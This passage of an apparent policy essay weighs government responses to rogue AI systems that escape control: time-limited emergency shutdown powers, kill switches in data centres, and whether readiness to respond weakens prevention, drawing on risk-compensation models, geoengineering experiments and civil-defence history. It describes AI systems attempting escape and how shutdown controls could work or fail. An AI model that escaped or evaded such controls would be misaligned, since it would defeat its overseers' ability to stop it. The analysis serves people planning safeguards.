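Companies may hesitate even when a shutdown is justified. Vermeer told Hall that their incentives are "just not aligned to use a kill switch", because stopping a system has operational costs and helps competitors. A few false alarms would make them more reluctant. Governments could compensate companies for mistaken shutdowns, which would make readiness more expensive but give companies less reason to delay.

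Much of the harm would fall on people with no connection to the rogue system. Cutting the power to a shared data centre could also shut down other tenants' systems, perhaps including a hospital's records. Public reactions could add to the damage. In two of RAND's exercises, participants disagreed about whether to encourage civilians to destroy dangerous machines. Some saw this as civil defence, while others feared that people would wreck equipment the country would need for its recovery.

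Emergency powers can also outlast the emergency or serve another purpose. In May 2025, according to *The President and the Power Grid*, the Energy Department used section 202(c) to stop the planned retirement of the J.H. Campbell coal plant in Michigan. The order was for 90 days. The Regulatory Review's *The Energy Department Is Trying to Rewrite the Federal Power Act* (2026) reports that by July 2026 the department had extended it four times and issued similar orders for coal plants in four other states. The article is critical, and its writers had submitted a brief in the court case over the plant. The Sierra Club, an environmental group, puts the cost to electricity customers at more than $230 million, according to Utility Dive. Opponents argue that the law covers only real emergencies, and a federal appeals court had not ruled on the Campbell order as of July.

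The 90-day limit gave little protection because the department could renew its own order. A law on AI shutdowns could instead let officials act immediately but make their order lapse after 72 hours unless a court confirms it, so that the same officials could not extend it indefinitely.

A government could still do a lot of damage in 72 hours, for instance by switching off a popular AI service just before an election. The law would therefore also need to define the emergency narrowly, which is difficult while governments and developers disagree about what a loss of control is. Participants in two of RAND's exercises raised security and civil rights concerns about putting shutdown switches into many kinds of networked products. Anyone who gained control of such switches, including a hostile government, could disable machines that were working properly.

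## Whether readiness to respond weakens support for prevention

Crowding out happens when people put less effort into prevention because they have the capacity to respond. The lost effort doesn't appear in any budget, but it makes escapes more likely, so response does less good than it seems to.

Cutting back on prevention is sometimes reasonable, because being ready to respond makes an escape less dangerous. *Climate Games* (Andrews, Delton and Kline, 2024), a book of experiments on how people prevent disasters, uses the term "moral hazard" only when the new risks people take outweigh the protection they have gained. In the worked example, if half of all escapes are slow, four extra units of response remove 37.5% of the risk. The chance of an escape would have to rise by 60% to cancel that reduction, and a rise of 10% would still leave the risk much lower than before.

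### Who might relax

Readiness to respond could weaken prevention if the public stops demanding limits on AI, governments move money from prevention to response, or companies take more risks because a response is in place. Versions of these arguments appear in writing about AI, but they rest mostly on assertion or theory.

Yudkowsky and Soares come closest to arguing that readiness to respond weakens public support for prevention. In *Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to their book, they predict that people will get used to AI systems trying to escape, because each attempt will be only a little more competent than the last and none will make news until one succeeds. They are writing about warnings rather than response teams, but a team that quietly contained every early escape could make people get used to them faster.

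Few people, if any, seem to think that governments or companies are already neglecting prevention of rogue AI in favour of response. The opposite complaint is more common. Mengesha, a researcher at the University of Amsterdam, argues that companies' safety policies neglect how organisations would coordinate if prevention failed.

Some supporters of resilience want it to replace certain kinds of prevention. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) present adaptation as a complement to controls on what AI systems can do, much as societies adapt to climate change while also cutting emissions. But they think a well-adapted society could allow more open release of powerful models, and they count this as a benefit. Someone who believes that open release makes a rogue AI more likely would see this as preparation crowding out prevention.

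Preparing for a disaster could also strengthen support for prevention by making the danger vivid. A minister who has taken part in an exercise in which AI agents seize factories may want stricter rules for developers. This is as speculative as the worry about complacency. RAND or anyone else who runs such exercises could easily test it by asking participants before and after how strongly they support prevention.

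### How a company could use up a safety gain

The most careful account of companies' behaviour is Philip Trammell's *Notes on risk compensation*. Risk compensation is people's tendency to behave more dangerously once something becomes safer. For example, the economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that drivers had largely offset improvements in car safety by driving more dangerously.

Trammell imagines a company that chooses how capable to make its AI after outsiders have done some amount of safety work. Greater capability, C, is worth more to the company if nothing goes wrong but makes a catastrophe more likely. Safety work, S, makes a given level of capability less dangerous. If the chance of survival is e^(−C/S), the company chooses C to maximise

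e^(−C/S) × (C + k)

where k is how much better the company considers life without AI than a catastrophe. The best choice is C = S − k, or zero if S is smaller than k. With k at 1, the company builds nothing when S is 1, and everyone survives. When S is 2, it sets C at 1 and the chance of survival is 61%. When S is 4, it sets C at 3 and the chance falls to 47%. More safety work has made a catastrophe more likely, because it persuaded the company to build something it would otherwise have considered too dangerous.

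The result is this extreme partly because the benefits of capability are unlimited in the model. Trammell contrasts this with aviation. If aeroplanes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' prototypes, hardly anyone would fly and there would be fewer crashes. But once planes were safe enough for wide use, further improvements made each flight much safer, since passengers gain little from reckless flying. Trammell doesn't know how large the effect is for AI. He suggests that training methods that make chatbots more reliable may have made some companies comfortable releasing more capable models.

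*Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) discusses the same danger, which it calls "the dangerous valley problem". The paper is about alignment research, which is a form of prevention, so risk compensation is an objection to prevention as well as to response. A company that takes more risks because a government could contain an escape might also take more risks because researchers have made an escape less likely. Risk compensation should therefore affect how a budget is divided only if one kind of spending encourages more risk-taking than the other.

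Readiness to respond might encourage less carelessness if the response hurts the developer. A publicly funded team that cleans up after an AI escapes and compensates the victims would protect a careless developer from the consequences. A power to shut down the developer's data centres would add to those consequences, which could make the developer more careful.

### The dikes and the stockpile

A government could also crowd out prevention by accident. *National Adversity* (Ihori and McGuire, 2008) explains how, using the example of an island that floods every other year without dikes, one year in six with 6-foot dikes, and one year in eleven with 15-foot dikes. The island can also store food in dry years to eat in the next flood. The dikes are self-protection, and the stockpile is self-insurance.

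Dikes make the stockpile easier to fill because they lengthen the time between floods. To have 50 tonnes of food ready for a flood, an island without dikes must set aside all 50 in the single dry year between floods. With 6-foot dikes, it can set aside 10 tonnes a year for five dry years, and with 15-foot dikes, 5 tonnes a year for ten.

Now suppose separate agencies run the dikes and the stockpile. In this invented example, the island produces 100 a year, a flood destroys 60, and 6-foot dikes cost 5 a year.

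| | No dikes | 6-foot dikes |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency of floods | Every second year | Every sixth year |
| Food set aside in each dry year | 30 | 10 |
| Left to consume in a dry year | 70 | 85 |
| Left to consume in a flood year | 70 | 85 |

In both columns, the stockpile agency has made people equally well off in flood years and dry years. The dike agency sees no difference between the two and concludes that preventing floods achieves nothing. It stops paying for dikes, and everyone's consumption falls from 85 to 70. The dike agency wrongly treats the cost of filling the stockpile as fixed, when the dikes were keeping it low.

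Ihori and McGuire call this self-inflicted moral hazard, because the island isn't passing its costs on to anyone else. A government that coordinated the agencies would keep spending on dikes until the last pound reduced average flood damage by a pound. They argue that without coordination, governments focus too much on insurance and too little on making wars and catastrophes less likely.

The dikes disappear completely in this example because the stockpile covers the whole loss. No response to a rogue AI could reverse all the harm, so a ministry responsible for prevention would still see an obvious difference between a year with an escape and a year without one. The saving that the dike agency overlooks is also smaller for AI. A response unit costs about the same whether its staff expect an escape every five years or every fifty, although fewer escapes would mean fewer damaging shutdowns.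 The model is therefore better evidence that separate agencies could neglect prevention than that they would abandon it.

Countries can also get the balance wrong collectively. Ihori and McGuire show that allies have an incentive to specialise, with one paying for protection and another for insurance, and suggest that the United States and Japan do this in defence. Countries could divide work on AI in a similar way, with those that host the leading developers handling prevention and the others preparing for an escape. Each group would benefit from the other's work, but the countries preparing for an escape would have little control over how likely it was.

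### What happened when people learned about a backstop

The closest experiments concern solar geoengineering, cooling the planet by reflecting some sunlight into space. Like a response to rogue AI, it would limit the damage without removing the cause. Climate researchers have worried for decades that merely discussing it would weaken support for cutting emissions.

In most experiments, learning about a possible response hasn't weakened public support for prevention. Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo (2024), in *Moral hazards and solar radiation management*, paid 2,284 Americans to read short texts on several subjects, so that they wouldn't guess the study was about climate change. One group read about solar geoengineering, another about ordinary ways of cutting emissions and a third about racism. Participants could then give up to 30 pence of their earnings to a charity. In the geoengineering group,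 15.4% chose a climate charity, compared with 14.3% and 14.8% in the others. Reading about geoengineering also had no significant effect on clicks on a climate petition, support for a carbon tax or people's plans to reduce their own emissions.

Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo conclude that any effect on the chance of donating was smaller than five percentage points, but such an effect could still be large. When only about 15% of people donate, a drop of nearly five points would mean losing almost a third of the donors.

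Two other studies found that a backstop increased support for prevention. In *Does solar geoengineering crowd out climate change mitigation efforts?*, Cherry, Kallbekken and colleagues (2021) asked 1,571 American adults how they would vote on a carbon tax costing the average person $10 a month. Among those who had first read about solar geoengineering, 68.7% supported the tax, compared with 65.5% of the rest. This gap could easily be chance, but after adjusting for people's other characteristics, the difference was 3.5 percentage points and statistically significant. The increase came entirely from people with egalitarian or communitarian views. The vote was hypothetical, so nobody had to pay the tax.

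In *Climate cooperation in the shadow of solar geoengineering* (Cherry, Kroll and colleagues, 2022), 120 students played a game for money in groups of three. Each player could spend up to 100 units on preventing a loss that would affect the whole group. Some groups could also use geoengineering afterwards, which was free but offered only partial protection. Players with this option spent an average of 41 units on prevention, compared with 33 for players without it.

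Players may have spent more on prevention because they feared the backstop. Any player could impose more geoengineering than the others wanted, which would cost the others money, and spending more on prevention reduced the need for it. A plan to switch off a country's electricity might similarly increase support for preventing rogue AI, but a plan to install hand-operated switches probably wouldn't frighten anyone enough to have that effect.

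The largest study, *Presenting Balanced Geoengineering Information Has Little Effect on Mitigation Engagement* (Merk and Wagner, 2022), had mixed results. About 340,000 Facebook users saw advertisements for an American environmental group. Some mentioned solar geoengineering or removing carbon dioxide from the air, and others mentioned only cutting emissions. In most versions, mentioning geoengineering or carbon removal made little difference to how many people "liked" the group's page. But newsletter sign-ups, which take more effort, fell among liberals from 2.06% to between 0.89% and 1.32%, and also fell among moderates.

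This could be crowding out, but sign-ups fell even when the advertisement warned readers not to let these technologies distract them from cutting emissions. People may have been less interested because the subject was unfamiliar. A "like" or a newsletter subscription is also a much smaller commitment than accepting a costly law.

### When leaders expect people to relax

Worrying that readiness to respond will crowd out prevention can itself do harm. In a game designed by Andrews and colleagues, four citizens with 100 tokens each had to contribute 160 between them to prevent a disaster in which they would lose everything. A fifth player, the policymaker, could deploy free geoengineering that would avert the disaster with a probability between 10% and 90%, and only the policymaker knew the exact figure. If geoengineering failed, the group was no worse off, so the policymaker had reason to withhold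 it only if the citizens were likely to contribute less because of it.

The citizens didn't contribute less. In a second experiment, the researchers hid even the range of possible success rates from half of the citizens, to give them more room for wishful thinking, and again found no moral hazard. Yet many policymakers seem to have expected moral hazard. When geoengineering had a 90% chance of success, 99% of policymakers used it, but when the chance was 10%, only 39% did, even though it was free and might have saved the group.

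Officials who refuse to fund a response to rogue AI because they fear complacency could be making the same mistake. But Andrews and colleagues chose rules that made the backstop free and kept it from backfiring. A real response unit costs money and can do damage, so officials may have good reasons not to fund one.

### Why companies and states may behave differently

Some studies of the public are less reassuring. In a survey summarised by TABLE, a research platform, 70% of participants supported a carbon tax when it was the only option, but only 55% did when they could also choose a "green nudge", a mild measure that steers people's choices without taxing them. In a repeat of the survey, support fell from 72% to 63% when the nudge was offered.

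The results may differ because of how the studies presented the alternative. Participants in the nudge survey chose between a painful measure and an easy one, while most participants in the geoengineering studies only learned that a technology existed. A legislature considering a pause on AI development and a bill on emergency shutdowns in the same session would face a choice more like the one in the nudge survey. If this explanation is right, readiness to respond would be most likely to weaken support for prevention when politicians present it as an alternative.

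Companies and governments also differ from the people in these experiments. A developer profits directly from moving faster, has rivals who may overtake it, and employs people who can work out how much a backstop protects it. Even the participants who played policymakers in the geoengineering game were ordinary people recruited online. A critic in Issues in Science and Technology's *Solar Climate Intervention* complains that a review of this research emphasised effects on individuals over political and systemic ones. Merk and Wagner suspect that outcomes in practice may depend more on policymakers' perceptions and on vested interests.

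At least one politician has clearly used a backstop to argue against prevention. In *Geoengineering*, Wagner (2021) recalls that Newt Gingrich, a former Speaker of the US House of Representatives, wrote a 2008 op-ed promoting geoengineering as a reason to ease off emissions cuts, while Congress was fighting over a major climate bill. The bill never passed, but one op-ed is weak evidence that geoengineering contributed much to its failure. In *Moral Hazard and Solar Geoengineering*, Wagner predicts that vested interests will certainly use the technology as another reason to do too little. AI developers who oppose limits on training could use a government's shutdown powers in the same way, even if those powers had not made the public any less worried about rogue AI.

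### Fallout shelters and disaster relief

Civil defence, which RAND has suggested as one model for resilience to AI, caused a long dispute of this kind during the Cold War. When President John F. Kennedy asked Congress to fund fallout shelters in 1961, supporters such as the strategist Herman Kahn thought that preparations could save millions of lives and make American threats more credible. The many opponents of civil defence feared that leaders who thought their country could survive a nuclear war would take more risks, and that citizens would be less determined to stop them.

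History doesn't settle who was right. Few American families built shelters, so the claim that shelters bred complacency was never properly tested. In Britain, civil defence seems to have alarmed people instead. In 1980 the government published *Protect and Survive*, a booklet about sheltering at home from a nuclear attack. The historian E. P. Thompson answered with a pamphlet, *Protest and Survive*, and the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament grew rapidly over the next few years. But NATO had also just decided to station new American missiles in Europe, so it is impossible to tell how much the booklet contributed.

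The British advice, which included building a shelter from doors taken off their hinges, struck many readers as hopeless. A more convincing plan might have reassured them. If so, how much a response plan weakens support for prevention depends on how convincing it looks, which may have little to do with whether it would work.

In a 2009 paper on American presidential elections from 1988 to 2004, the political scientists Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra found that voters rewarded the president's party for relief spending after a natural disaster but not for spending on preparedness. Yet Healy and Malhotra estimated that a dollar spent on preparedness prevented about $15 of later damage.

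For rogue AI, alignment research and shutdown drills would both count as preparedness, so voters would reward neither. Generous spending after a disaster may be prevention's biggest competitor for political support, and it would compete with response capacity too.

### Companies that expect a public revolt

AI companies seem to expect a disaster to turn people against them. In *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*, Curi (2026) reported for Axios in October that top executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies were privately planning for the political reaction to a catastrophic AI incident. They thought the most likely kind was a cyberattack that cut people off from banking, the internet or even power and water. Many people in the industry expected a major incident within six to twelve months. OpenAI told Axios that its exercises help it prepare for a range of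 scenarios, which it doesn't treat as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment.

According to Curi, this planning consists mainly of efforts to educate members of Congress. Executives see no chance of AI regulation passing now, but they want to influence the laws that politicians will seek after the first catastrophe. Such preparation protects the companies more than the public. If it succeeded, it could prevent the strict rules that would otherwise follow a disaster. It might also lead to better rules, if legislators who know little about AI would otherwise write them in a panic.

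Curi doesn't report that any company takes more risks because it has made these plans. The plans do suggest that executives expect a disaster to hurt them politically, which gives them a reason to avoid one. A government that kept the first incident small would reduce that political damage, and some campaigners for prevention might be tempted to oppose response for that reason. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument offers little support for doing so. They think that a clear AI disaster probably wouldn't implicate superintelligence, and they advise people to react to the warnings they already have. Leaving the public unprotected in the hope of a useful shock would also certainly do harm, and it might not increase support for prevention.

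### Adding crowding out to the worked example

The earlier calculation assumed that response spending has no effect on prevention beyond the money it uses. To relax this, let m be the number of further units of prevention that disappear for each unit spent on response. Out of a budget of 10, spending y on response then leaves 10 − (1 + m)y units of effective prevention, and the remaining risk is

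R = 2^(−(10 − (1 + m)y)/10) × [(1 − s) + s × 2^(−y/2)]

Response is now the better use of money only while slow scenarios make up more than (1 + m)/5 of the bracket, instead of one fifth. Solving for y gives

y = 2 × log₂(s(4 − m) / ((1 − s)(1 + m)))

A negative m means readiness increases prevention, as in the studies where geoengineering made people more willing to act. The figures in the table apply if half of all escapes are slow.

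| m | Best response spending | Remaining risk | Remaining risk if the planner still spends 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.25 | 5.0 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| 0 | 4.0 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| 0.5 | 2.4 | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| 1 | 1.2 | 0.49 | 0.54 |
| 1.5 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.63 |

Mild crowding out changes the best split a lot, but ignoring it makes the outcome only slightly worse. If m is 0.5, a planner who ignores crowding out and spends 4 on response leaves a risk of 0.47, compared with 0.46 under the best split. The loss grows quickly as m rises, and once m exceeds about 0.7, spending 4 on response is worse than spending nothing on it.

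How much crowding out is tolerable also depends on s. Response should get nothing once m reaches 5s − 1, which is 3 if s is 0.8 but only 0.7 if s is 0.34. People who expect rapid AI progress therefore have more reason to worry about crowding out, even if they expect no more of it than others do.

Nobody has measured m for AI. The experiments on the public found small effects in both directions, which suggests a value near zero. A high value is more plausible for companies. A company that is ready to respond might build a dangerous model it would otherwise have decided not to build, and that could outweigh anything a response unit achieves.

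If companies undid the same share of every reduction in risk, whether it came from prevention or response, both would work less well, but the best split between them wouldn't change. So m should include only the extra risk-taking that response causes and prevention doesn't.

The formula also assumes that crowding out grows with spending, but people might cut prevention merely because a plan exists. This matters most for the cheap legal and organisational measures. If these halve the danger from slow escapes, as assumed earlier, they do as much good at s = 0.5 as about 4 units of prevention, so they would still be worth having unless their existence led people to abandon roughly that much. At s = 0.2 the figure is about 1.4 units, a smaller margin but still a comfortable one for a few laws and contact lists.

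### Ways to keep prevention in place

A legislature could release money for response only if spending on prevention hasn't fallen. Some US federal grants to states have a similar condition, known as "maintenance of effort". The rule would stop a finance ministry from paying for shutdown drills out of the alignment budget, although officials could get around it by relabelling other spending as prevention.

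Making help for companies conditional is harder. A government can't credibly threaten to ignore an AI's escape if the developer broke its safety commitments, since everyone else would suffer. The conditions therefore have to apply before anything goes wrong.

Insurers have long dealt with this problem. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) describes how they make customers pay part of each loss, charge riskier customers more, inspect customers, and refuse cover to those who don't meet safety standards. A government could adapt some of these tools by charging developers a yearly levy for response capacity and basing each company's share on inspections. A developer that could halve a normal share of $200 million by passing a demanding test of its containment would have a reason to improve its own prevention.

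Some evidence suggests that monitoring works. In an American study of car insurance, safer drivers were more likely to accept monitoring in return for a possible discount, and those who accepted became 30% safer still. But making a developer pay part of the loss doesn't deter it from risks so large that it wouldn't survive to pay, so inspections and conditions set in advance matter more for the worst cases.

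Ihori and McGuire's island needs a different remedy. A single office could set the budgets for both prevention and response, or the agency responsible for prevention could decide first and receive credit for any response costs it saves. For AI, this credit should include the damage avoided when prevention makes shutdowns unnecessary.

Regulators could also refuse to let developers count public response capacity when they argue that a model is safe enough to train or release. And whenever a response team has to contain an escaped system, the law could require its developer to stop training similar models until investigators have explained how it got out. This would make it harder for people to get used to successful rescues, because each one would lead to more prevention.

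Governments should be frank about what their response plans can't do. A reader of Trammell's post suggested publicising the difference whenever a safety measure reduces risk by much less than people believe. For example, a government should admit that it has no reliable way to remove a highly capable system that has spread around the world. It could do this without revealing specific weaknesses, such as which power stations still lack manual controls.
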